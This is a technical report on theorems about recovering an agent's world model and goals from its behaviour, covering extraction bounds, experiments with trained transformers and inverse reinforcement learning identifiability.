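A system that only ever reacts, however well, thus escapes the theorem. The need for a model comes from tasks with several steps.

### An experiment with trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which most transitions were impossible. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in this environment, using longer records to produce more competent agents. For each record length, they retrained the agent ten times on different records and averaged the results.

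The agents did not meet the theorem's conditions. At every length of training and every goal depth, they failed completely at some goals. A failure rate of 1 makes the denominator of the bound zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about such an agent. The procedure still worked, and the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed at or below 0.04.

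This goes further than the simulation of the 2024 theorem, which involved no trained agents. It suggests that an observer can recover a good model from an agent that is competent on average, even if it does badly on some goals. But the environment was tiny and the agents could see all of it. The number of transitions to query grows with the square of the number of states, and the paper leaves scalable versions of the procedure to future work.

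### New goals and new environments

An agent that can handle new goals can't necessarily handle new environments. Suppose a door has an electric lock and a lamp. When a robot presses a button, the lamp lights and the door unlocks 60% of the time, and otherwise neither happens. The lamp's circuit might release the lock, or the lock might switch on the lamp. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so the best plan for any goal is also the same, and a robot that only has to handle new goals never needs to find out which is true.

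Then a technician rigs the lamp to stay on. If the lamp releases the lock, the door always opens. If the lock controls the lamp, the door still opens only 60% of the time. A robot with another route that works 80% of the time should use the door in the first case and the other route in the second. To respond well to this shift, the robot has to know whether the lamp controls the lock or the lock controls the lamp. The two change at the same moment, and the transition probabilities don't show which causes the other.

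Richens and colleagues conclude that generalising to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than generalising to new goals. This is right about relations between simultaneous variables, but not always about the effects of actions. In the last version of the guessing game, an agent with one goal could adapt perfectly to every local shift while its choices left the effect of its own action undetermined, which could not happen with an agent competent at many chained goals. An agent that is robust to many shifts is therefore only guaranteed to know everything that robustness to goals requires if it also handles many goals.

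Pursuing goals does require an agent to learn some causal facts. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that if choosing an action counts as an intervention, the recovered probabilities describe what would happen if the agent took each action, not just what tends to follow it. They do not determine *counterfactuals*, or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion.

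His proof uses two possible mechanisms for a light with two buttons. In the first, a hidden coin toss determines whether the light comes on, whichever button the agent presses. In the second, one button works when the coin lands heads and the other when it lands tails. Each button works half the time under both mechanisms. If the agent presses one button and the light comes on, the other button would also have worked under the first mechanism but not under the second. Even an agent that is optimal for every diagnostic goal gives the observer no way to distinguish the two mechanisms.

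### Agents that randomise or perform unevenly

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and that the bound on its failure rate holds for every goal. Many trained systems violate both assumptions.

An agent that tosses a coin to choose between bell and horn, then carries out its choice perfectly, succeeds half the time on every either-or goal. Its failure rate is at most 0.5, but the observer learns nothing from its choices. Cifuentes proves that the observer can still recover the model from an agent that randomises if its failure rate is below 0.5, though with a looser guarantee. For a probability of 0.5, 25 attempts and a failure rate of 0.25, his bound is about 0.22, compared with 0.12 for an agent that never randomises.

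Nayebi allows random choices and replaces the failure rate on every goal with an average. His starting point is a single bet with two options whose chances of success add up to one. Let m be the distance of either chance from one half, and w the probability that the agent picks the worse option. The agent's regret, as a proportion of the best achievable success rate, is then

δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

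If the options succeed 80% and 20% of the time, m is 0.3 and the fraction is 0.75. A regret of 0.06 then means the agent bets wrongly 8% of the time. If the options succeed 55% and 45% of the time, the same regret allows it to bet wrongly 33% of the time. An agent with low regret can therefore err often only on bets that are close to even, where a mistake lowers its chance of success only slightly.

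Applied to the either-or goals, this gives Nayebi's first theorem. For each transition, the observer adds up the probabilities with which the agent sounds its horn across all values of k, subtracts one half and divides by the number of attempts N. If the agent's average regret over all transitions and all values of k is δ̄, one version of the bound on the average error is

2/√N + δ̄/0.75,

plus a small term that shrinks as 1/N. (The constants come from treating bets with m below 0.3 as uninformative.) With 400 attempts and an average regret of 0.03, this comes to about 0.14.

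The first term shrinks as the goals get longer, but the second does not, because an agent can have low average regret and still have learned nothing about a small share of the transitions. The trained agents in the experiment were uneven in this way, so a bound based on average regret suits them better than one that a single complete failure makes useless.

### Agents that cannot see the whole state

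Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent sees only part of the current state. The answer depends on how the observer phrases the goals.

Cifuentes keeps goals that refer to the true state and shows that the observer can still recover every transition probability, even if the robot is completely blind. After ringing its bell, a blind robot can act at random. Since the goal has no deadline, the robot will eventually stand in front of the door and push it ten times. Its chance of success depends on the door exactly as before, though it may never find out that it has succeeded. The only decision that matters is the first one, and to make it well the robot needs to know how often the door opens.

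Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive. It depends on the goals having no deadlines, and he notes that it might fail if slow success counted for less. It also depends on success being judged by someone who can see the true state. If the goals referred to the robot's own observations, a blind robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the building.

Nayebi works with goals about observations and accepts a weaker conclusion. In his setup, a *test* consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of possible observations. The agent reports a bet on whether its observations will fall in that set before carrying out the actions. An observer can hope to recover only the agent's predictions of what it will see, because different hidden mechanisms may produce the same observations.

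His second theorem extends the wrong-bet calculation to these tests. Suppose the average regret is 0.03 and half of the tests are lopsided, with a chance of success of at least 80% or at most 20%. On those tests, the agent bets wrongly no more than 0.03/(0.5 × 0.75) = 8% of the time. A competent agent must therefore have some way to tell which way most lopsided bets will go.

An agent can know the best bet without knowing the exact odds. For example, suppose a hidden switch is on with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another. The agent will see the switch's position at the next step, after which it never changes, and the agent's actions do not affect it. The best bet on every test is the same in both environments, so even a perfect agent's choices do not reveal whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9.

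Nayebi's third theorem solves this with *threshold bets*, in which the agent chooses between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Offered a 75% lottery, the agent in the first environment takes the lottery and the agent in the second bets on the switch. By varying the lottery, the observer finds the point at which the agent changes its mind, much as the mixing probability q did in the guessing game. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error of the recovered predictions is at most

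2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

Ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.005 give 0.0125, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.11.

This yields one prediction at a time. The fourth theorem recovers a compact rule for updating the predictions if a finite list of test probabilities summarizes the agent's situation and each action and observation changes the list linearly. Nayebi expects these conditions to hold in restricted, resettable settings, and recommends the test-by-test method for open-ended ones.

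The fifth theorem is about memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, and the robot can tell them apart only by remembering how it got there. Going forward leads to a charger 80% of the time in one corridor and 20% of the time in the other. A robot that doesn't remember has to bet the same way in both, and however it mixes its bets, its regret averages 0.375 across the two. If its average regret across an evaluation of such paired histories is only 0.03, then it can confuse histories that call for opposite bets, with odds this lopsided, in at most 0.03/0.375 = 8% of cases. In corollaries, Nayebi applies the same bound to modular tasks and changing regimes.

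The memory theorem constrains the agent's internal state more than the 2025 theorem does, because it rules out any state that merges the two histories. But all of these conclusions depend on the tests, since an agent has no reason to keep two histories apart if the difference doesn't matter to any tested goal.

### What a policy for one reward reveals

Most work in reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a single reward. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the resulting policy says about the environment. They consider an observer who knows the reward and starts out regarding all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. If the reward is not the same in every state, this conveys exactly

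n log₂ m bits,

where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions.

With three states and two actions, there are eight possible policies, each assigning one action to each state. In almost every environment, exactly one of them is optimal. Each policy is optimal in the same share of environments, because swapping the effects of the two actions in a state turns an environment that favours one policy into one that favours another. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to one eighth, which amounts to three bits of information. The result holds whether the agent maximises total reward over a fixed number of steps, discounted reward, or long-run average reward.

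In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy for a single goal conveys at most about 46 bits. That is roughly one bit for every 41 of the environment's 1,900 independent transition probabilities, which is far from a full model. A goal-conditioned policy can convey more because it contains a different response for every goal. Richens and Everitt's observer learns more from a single goal by watching the agent in many altered environments.

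The calculation covers optimal, deterministic policies without memory in fully observable environments. Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal policies to future work.

### The goal as an input

In the 2025 theorem and its extensions, the agent receives its goal from outside. An observer can therefore use the office robot's switch from horn to bell to infer how often the door opens, but not whether the robot prefers it open or shut.

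Because the robot is assumed to follow instructions competently, such a preference can have little effect on what it does during the tests. Suppose the robot liked the door to stay shut and therefore always rang its bell. When k is 0, it would meet the goal only by failing ten times in a row, which happens about six times in a million, while sounding the horn would almost guarantee success. Its failure rate on that goal would be very close to 1. An agent with a low failure rate on the whole family of goals has to pursue each half of a goal when the odds favour that half, regardless of its other preferences.

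The premise covers only the agent's behavior during the tests. The observer would recover the same model from two robots that respond identically to every instruction, even if one switches itself off when it has no instructions and the other goes round the building collecting keys.

Doing whatever the current instruction says is a lasting objective for both robots only in the attributed sense, and it fits any competent instruction-follower. The person who gives the instructions alone decides how events in the building rank, so eight trips through the door can be better than three under one instruction and worse under the next.

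The agents that Harwood and colleagues study are closer to having a goal of their own, since each maximises one fixed reward. But the observer has to know that reward to learn anything about the environment, and cannot infer it from the policy alone. In the small example, each of the eight policies is optimal in one eighth of environments, whatever the reward. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the environment is therefore equally likely to see any given policy under any reward, so the optimal policy alone gives this observer no evidence about which reward the agent maximises.

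## What "the agent contains a model" means

In both proofs, the observer extracts the model. The agent only chooses actions, and it may never perform anything like the observer's calculation. Richens and colleagues therefore claim only that learning a competent policy is informationally equivalent to learning a world model. They say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. They also say it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. Levine reads the 2024 theorem the same way, and adds that it leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally.

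For imperfect agents, even the equivalence is loose. Of two office robots with a failure rate of 0.5, one may ring its bell at k = 6 while the other sounds its horn. An observer with an accurate model of the door can calculate a policy at least as good as either robot's, but can't tell from the model which policy each robot has.

Richens and colleagues point out that a network's actions depend on its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, so the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must encode a model too. But the observer has to combine the agent's responses to a great many instructions, and the network computes each response in a separate run, so the whole model may not be present in any one run.

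### A lookup table

An observer can recover an approximate probability even from an agent that looks up its answers in a table, which might seem to need no model. In the guessing game, Y is 1 with probability 0.8, but somebody then sets it to 0 with probability q. Suppose the player rounds q to the nearest tenth and uses an eleven-entry table that gives "guess 1" up to 0.3 and "guess 0" from 0.4. This player switches at q = 0.35 instead of the optimal 0.375, so its regret never exceeds 0.04. From the switch, the observer calculates a probability of 1/(2 × 0.65) = 0.77, close to the true value of 0.8.

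So the table satisfies the theorem. Its eleven answers together contain information about how often Y is 1, even though none of them is a probability. Whoever wrote the table may have found the best guess for each q by trial and error, without estimating that frequency.

The player still can't do much with it. Suppose a correct guess of 1 now earns two points. A player that had stored the number 0.8 could work out that it should switch at q = 0.583, but the player with the table would keep switching at 0.35 until someone wrote a new table. This weakens both papers' suggestion that the theorems might explain abilities that agents were never trained to have. Such abilities require an agent to apply the information to a new task, and the theorems do not prove that it can.

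The usual reply is that a table would be far too big. Suppose the environment has ten binary variables. A local intervention can leave a variable alone, swap its values, set it to 0 or set it to 1, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. With two actions and nothing to observe, the table needs one bit per combination, or about a million bits. If each variable has at most three direct causes, it needs at most eight probabilities, one for each combination of the causes' values, so the whole causal network needs at most 80. At 16 bits each, these take at most 1,280 bits.

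A million bits is only 131 kilobytes, which a modern computer can easily store. But with thirty variables, the table would need about 10¹⁸ entries, while the causal network would need at most 240 probabilities. These counts leave out random mixtures of interventions, for which Richens and Everitt also require low regret. There are infinitely many mixtures, so any finite table has to round, as the guesser's does.

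An agent with limited memory would therefore do better to store the causal network, or something like it. The same is true of an agent that learned from a limited number of examples, because a table has no entry for a shift that never came up in training. But the theorems assume only that the agent performs well, and do not restrict how much it can store or how it learned. A limit on response time would favour the table, since looking up an answer is usually quicker than calculating one. Even a strict memory limit only favours some short procedure that gives good answers, which need not be a causal network with a separate entry for each mechanism. Inferring a goal from behaviour would raise the same problem, because a bundle of separate values might produce the same choices as a single goal.

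Both theorems also assume that the agent is told either which shift has occurred or which goal to pursue. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops this assumption. An agent that sees only its own history must hold any information about its current environment in memory, so a theorem about such an agent must concern how its memory states relate to its histories. Nayebi's result about the two identical corridors is a theorem of this kind, though it doesn't specify what form the memory takes.

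### The true model and the agent's own model

The observer recovers a model of the actual environment, but an agent's own model may be false. Levine describes a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as its destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The theorems would not reveal the drone's mistaken map, because the drone fails too badly to meet their standard of competence.

Richens and colleagues show how to recover the agent's own model by changing the premise. Let M be that model, and let P_M(ψ | π) be the probability, calculated from M, that policy π achieves goal ψ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's policy must satisfy

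P_M(ψ | π) ≥ (1 − δ) × max P_M(ψ | π′),

where the maximum is over all possible policies π′. In other words, the agent does nearly as well as it could if its own model were true. The same procedure then returns M, with the same error bound.

Suppose the office robot believes that its door opens 40% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. It switches from horn to bell at k = 4, and the observer recovers 0.4. The robot is optimal according to its own model, so it meets the new premise with δ = 0. In reality, it has bet on getting through at most four times in ten tries, which happens about 5% of the time. The opposite bet would have won about 95% of the time. By the original standard, its failure rate on this goal is about 0.95.

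The new premise assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to prove that the agent has one. But it demands less of the agent than the classical representation theorems do when an observer wants to find out what the agent believes. Savage's theorem, for example, requires the agent to rank all the available actions, while the new premise only requires it to act in rough agreement with its model. The observer still needs to know the goal to infer the agent's beliefs.

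A switch at k = 4 could also come from a robot that knows the true figure but plans badly. The original theorem guarantees little about such a robot, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate what an agent knows. An observer who wrongly applied the new premise would conclude that the robot has a false belief. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) avoids this mistake by treating competence as local and certifying only some of the transitions in the recovered model. It makes no claim about the others, since poor performance there could come from bad planning or a wrong model.

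Researchers with access to the network can look for the missing knowledge in its activations. They typically train a *probe*, a simple model that predicts some fact about the environment from the activations. Richens and colleagues warn that this can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two jointly. Researchers next alter a feature and look for a matching change in behaviour, which Richens and colleagues think risks circularity. An agent that responds well to such changes is competent under interventions, and by the 2024 theorem, that already implies a causal model. But the test is circular only if researchers assume this competence, and they have evidence for it if they alter the feature and the behaviour changes as predicted.

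### Networks trained on taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether networks that give good directions have learned a coherent map. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

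All three networks did well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of journeys not in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues then took pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both routes, so a network that allows a continuation after only one of them has made a mistake. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The results for two of the networks were as follows.

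| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Same continuations after both routes | 10% | 50% |
| Valid journeys, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid journeys, detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid journeys, detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid journeys, detour at 50% of turns | 0% | 97% |

The difference probably comes from the training data, since shortest routes never include recovering from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. The network trained on synthetic games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. In both cases, the more robust network also had the more coherent model, as the theorems would suggest.

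But the random-walk network was not fully coherent either. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its directions, the map included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. A map reconstructed from correct directions, with random errors added at the network's own error rate, was much closer to the real one. A network can therefore navigate well, and even cope with detours, without a consistent map.

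Limited memory put little pressure on these networks to learn a map. A table of the best next turn for every pair of intersection and destination would need about 21 million entries. The smallest of the three networks, trained on shortest routes, had 89.3 million parameters, more than four per entry.

The collapse under detours also shows that this network lacked the competence the 2025 theorem requires, because it could not reliably reach its destination from wherever it was. Its goals were also unsuitable, because each instruction named a single destination. That is a goal of depth one, and the theorem's bound is uninformative at that depth.

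### Networks trained on orbits

Physics provides a stricter test, because one short law covers every case. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

They then trained the network a little further, to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for formulas that fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. In one, the force depended on the mass of one body but not on distance. The same search found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude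 that the network behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for particular tasks.

They also took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed the right set of legal moves. These networks seem to have kept as much information about the board as their original task required.

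The test measures what a network readily learns from a small amount of new data. It shows that the orbit network did not apply Newton's law to a new problem, but not that the information was missing. In principle, an observer could still recover the inverse-square law from the network's behaviour, by fitting ellipses to its predicted orbits and deriving the law from them.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. The 2025 study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read positions from the network's representations of the symbols, they got an R² of 0.86, which they consider too low for working out distances and forces.

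They trained new networks on plain coordinates, with some noise added so that the networks would learn to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could see and probed its activations for two kinds of quantity.

| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network could see two past positions, it computed something very close to Newton's forces. When it could see 100, it fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did, and predicted more accurately. So a network need not learn piecemeal rules, at least in this simplified setting where the strength of gravity is fixed. But the model it learned depended on how much of the past it could see, so accurate prediction alone did not determine the model. The probes show that a quantity is present in the network,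 but not that the network uses it.

A suitable shift could distinguish the two models. If a collision changed a planet's velocity, a network that calculates forces could predict the new orbit correctly after seeing two new positions, while a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian model would generalise to situations far outside the training data.

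None of the orbit networks satisfies the premises of either theorem. They choose no actions and pursue no goals, and they were trained to predict undisturbed orbits accurately, not to achieve low regret under interventions. Their failures are therefore not counterexamples, but they show that a network can predict familiar data almost perfectly without the robustness that the theorems assume. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, similarly warns that the standard pretraining of language models does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long sequences of actions.

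## Recovering a goal when the environment is known

For goals, the nearest equivalent to the world-model theorems is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell formalised in 2000. Researchers in this field have shown fairly precisely how much of a goal an observer can recover, and under what assumptions.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell gave an exact condition for a reward to fit a policy. Let R list the reward for arriving in each state. Let P_a hold the transition probabilities when the agent takes action a, and P_π those when it follows its policy. The *discount factor* γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

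(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

In words, the agent can never gain by taking action a once and then returning to its policy.

The condition always holds when every reward is zero. An indifferent agent may behave exactly like one with definite preferences, so observation cannot rule out indifference, and a method that always recognised indifference would misjudge some agents that do have preferences. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require a method to be right only about agents that are not indifferent.

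Even then, very different rewards can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a robot is in either an office or the corridor outside, and at each step it stays or moves to the other place. The discount factor is 0.5.

| Step | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the office | 0 | 0 |
| Office to corridor | 1 | 3 |
| Stay in the corridor | 1 | −1 |
| Corridor to office | 0 | −4 |

The plain reward gives the robot one point for every step that ends in the corridor. Under the shaped reward, the robot gets three points for entering the corridor, loses one for each step it stays there, and loses four for leaving. Under both, the best policy is to go to the corridor and stay there. From the office, this policy is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 under the plain reward and 3 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 2 under the shaped one. Every plan that starts in the office has the same total under both rewards,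 and every plan that starts in the corridor is worth four points less under the shaped one, so the choice between plans is unaffected.

The general recipe, *potential shaping*, assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward for going from s to s′ to

r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ is 0 for the office and 4 for the corridor. Along any path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the robot cannot change.

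*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses a further ambiguity, called S′-redistribution. For example, the office robot's door opens on 70% of pushes. A reward of 10 for every push that opens the door therefore averages 7 points a push, so it leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 7 for every push.

Neither ambiguity matters while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that if the agent randomises in one of two standard ways, the rewards that fit its policy differ only by shaping and redistribution, and all rank policies in the same order. More rewards fit a perfectly optimal agent, because its choices show which actions are best but not by how much. These rewards still have the same best policies, provided that the agent reveals every action that ties for best, but they can rank the other policies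 differently.

Rewards that lead to the same behavior can lead to different behavior once the discount factor or the environment changes. If the discount factor rises to 0.9, going to the corridor and staying there is worth 10 points under the plain reward. Under the shaped reward it is worth 3 − 9 = −6, so the robot does better to stay in the office. Or suppose the door begins to stick and opens on only 20% of pushes. A push still earns 7 points for a robot rewarded for pushing, but only 2 for one rewarded for getting through. If another route is worth 5, the first robot will keep pushing the door and the second will take the other route.

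Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are as wrong as a reward can be in the new environment. This is possible because a reward with extreme values can still fit the behaviour. For example, a robot that gains 3,007 points when the door opens and loses 6,993 when it sticks also averages 7 points a push. If the door opens 69% of the time instead of 70%, the average drops to −93. An observer could exclude such rewards as implausible, but not on the basis of the robot's behaviour.

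Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms make a judgement of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as different principles for selecting one reward from all those that fit. Ng and Russell's rule favours rewards that are zero in most states and under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives a single reward, but the agent would have made the same choices under many others.

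### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh call an ambiguity *representational* if it remains in every possible environment, and *experimental* if a suitable environment would remove it. When rewards depend only on the state, adding the same amount to every reward or multiplying them all by the same positive number never changes what the agent does, so this ambiguity is representational. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same preferences in different units. All other ambiguity is experimental, except when the agent is indifferent between all states.

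In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also receive a smaller reward at square y, which lies on some of the paths. The observer can find out which by moving the walls. Suppose x is now eleven steps away and y is four. If the agent goes to y, y must carry some reward, and the distances help show how large that reward is relative to the one at x.

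If the observer can set the transition probabilities freely, a few environments are enough to recover the agent's goal. The first stage finds the best and worst states by a knockout tournament. In each pairing, one action keeps the agent in its current state and another takes it to the rival state, so its choice shows which state it prefers. A single environment can hold a full round of the tournament.

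In the second stage, the observer places every other state on the scale between worst and best. In each of these states, the agent can either stay permanently or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The observer varies α to find the value at which the agent switches between staying and gambling, halving the range of possible values each time. The observer can again test all the states at once in a single environment.

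The number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the precision. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 environments would be enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven to narrow down α.

Few observers have this much control. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated an observer who could only move the walls of a 10 × 10 maze, in which one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged its worst square by more than 5 points on average. For observers with a limited set of environments, they propose choosing each environment to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as it can. They prove that this needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy.

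### How different the environments have to be

An observer may also have to work with whatever environments exist. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test of whether two environments are enough to recover the reward. It assumes that the agents randomise in a standard way and that the reward r(s, a) depends on the state and the action.

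Watching one expert leaves one free number for each state, much like the potential Φ(s), so there are |S| unknowns. A second expert in another environment adds |S| more. But if both experts have the same reward, the two sets of unknowns must imply the same r(s, a) for every action in every state, which gives |S||A| equations. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. The observer can recover the reward up to that constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank

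2|S| − 1.

The corridor robot has two states, so the required rank is 3. The matrix has that rank if the observer sees the robot act with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, even when nothing else differs. When Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states each, the rank was always the required 35.

If part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions, the observer cannot recover the full reward, however many experts it watches. For example, an agent that cannot affect the rain would behave the same with or without a bonus for every rainy day.

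The observer may still be able to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards recovered from two environments will work in a third exactly when watching an expert in the third would have revealed nothing more about the reward. They illustrate this with a model of a firm that invests under random productivity shocks. The matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. But any reward that fitted the firm's behaviour at two low levels of volatility also gave the best policy at fifteen times the higher level.

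The guarantee fails if the agent gains control over something it could not affect before. If an agent became able to make it rain, its behaviour would depend on whether its reward included the rainy-day bonus, and an observer could not have learned this from its earlier behaviour. An inferred goal is therefore least reliable just after an agent gains a new kind of power.

How much an environment reveals about an agent's goal depends on which outcomes the agent can trade off there. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments that differ in this way. A learner taught in the first recovers a reward that works in both, but even unlimited feedback in the second can leave an ambiguity about the reward that causes failures elsewhere.

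Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a procedure for choosing environments that comes with a guarantee. For each environment, they measure how strongly the best policy would respond to a small change in each component of the reward. If it would not respond at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal that component. The observer first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that is most informative about whatever is still uncertain.

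In every available environment, a policy trained on the recovered reward after n rounds falls short of the best achievable score by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/n. This rate does not depend on the number of environments. The same rate holds in new environments, except that some error remains if they depend on parts of the reward that could not be inferred from the available ones. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

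This is close to a goal version of the world-model theorems, but it assumes more about the agent. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the agent must be optimal apart from a known degree of randomness. An extension covers imperfect agents but adds an error proportional to how far they fall short.

### A theorem about trade-offs

Amin and Singh's gambles also lead to a result for agents that satisfy only a regret bound, like those in the world-model theorems. The derivation below is original to this report.

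Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, or take a gamble that gives outcome B with probability p and otherwise nothing. The scorer awards 3 points for A, 10 for B and 0 for a failed gamble. The gamble is worth 10p points on average, so an optimal agent starts to gamble once p passes 0.3. The observer knows p but not the points. At the switch, the two options are equally good, so

U(A) = 0.3 × U(B).

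The switch shows that A is worth 30% as much as B, but not how many points each is worth, since scores of 6 and 20 would produce the same behaviour. In the guessing game, the observer solved a similar equation with the score known and the probability unknown.

Now suppose the agent's regret can be as high as 0.5 on any choice. The two options differ by |10p − 3| points, so the agent may pick either one while p is between 0.25 and 0.35, but must pick the better one otherwise. If the observer locates the switch by random draws, as in the guessing game, the estimate of U(A)/U(B) will also be in that range.

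The method extends to any number of outcomes if the gamble is always between the best and the worst. For each other outcome X, the switching point gives

u(X) = (U(X) − U(worst)) / (U(best) − U(worst)),

which is 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. If regret is never more than a fraction ρ of the gap between best and worst, then every estimate is within ρ of the true value. In the example, ρ is 0.5/10 = 0.05. The observer needs to know ρ to judge the estimate, because a regret of half a point means nothing without the scale. If ρ could be as high as 0.3, an agent that always gambled would satisfy the bound, and its choices would reveal nothing about A.

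Conversely, somebody who used the estimated utilities to choose between any other gambles over the same outcomes would misjudge each option by at most ρ, and so lose at most 2ρ of the gap, or one point out of ten in the example. The policy and the scorer's utility therefore contain approximately the same information, as the policy and the causal model did in Richens and Everitt's theorem.

This assumes that the agent knows p and is trying to score well. If so, and if the agent has low regret on enough trade-offs, one can compute a utility function from its policy. As with the world-model theorems, the agent need not store that function, since a table of rules such as "gamble if p is above 0.3" would pass every test.

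### Stability as a premise

The derivation recovers a single utility function because it assumes that the scorer uses the same values, 3, 10 and 0, for every choice. Suppose instead that A is worth 3 points on weekdays and 6 at weekends. An agent with no regret would switch at 0.3 on weekdays and 0.6 at weekends, and an observer who looked at the two periods separately would recover both values. The argument doesn't require the two values to match. An observer who assumed a single utility function and pooled the whole week's choices would estimate a switching point of about 0.39, which is wrong for both weekdays and weekends.

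A claim that an agent's objective is stable needs a list of outcomes fixed in advance. Otherwise, one could restore a single utility function by treating "A on a weekday" and "A at the weekend" as different outcomes. The same method would work for any pattern of changing preferences, so the claim would exclude nothing. Whether an objective counts as stable can also depend on what rewards attach to. The robot that earns 10 points for getting through the door has the same reward in every building if rewards attach to outcomes. If they attach to states and actions, as in Rolland and colleagues' framework, a push is worth 7 points where the door opens 70% of the time and 2 points where it opens 20% of the time, so the reward appears to change between buildings.

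The world-model theorems do not have this problem, because an agent that is wrong about its environment performs worse. For example, a robot that misjudges how often its door opens will do worse at many different goals. Having an unusual goal makes a robot do worse only by the standards of someone who wanted something else. A comparable theorem about goals would need a separate argument that inconsistent objectives make an agent do worse by its own standards.

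Published results on recovering goals also assume, usually explicitly, that the goal stays the same when the environment changes. Rolland and colleagues assume that all their experts share one reward. They suggest that a single expert in a changing environment would work just as well, but only if its reward stays fixed. Villin and colleagues also assume one reward across all their environments. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* specifies that the utilities belong to the goal and do not vary with the environment.

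*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the reward change over time, which requires other assumptions in place of a fixed reward. Earlier methods either restricted how the reward could change or required the observer to know how many different rewards there were. The paper's method instead assumes that the reward has a simple structure, either sparse or low-rank.

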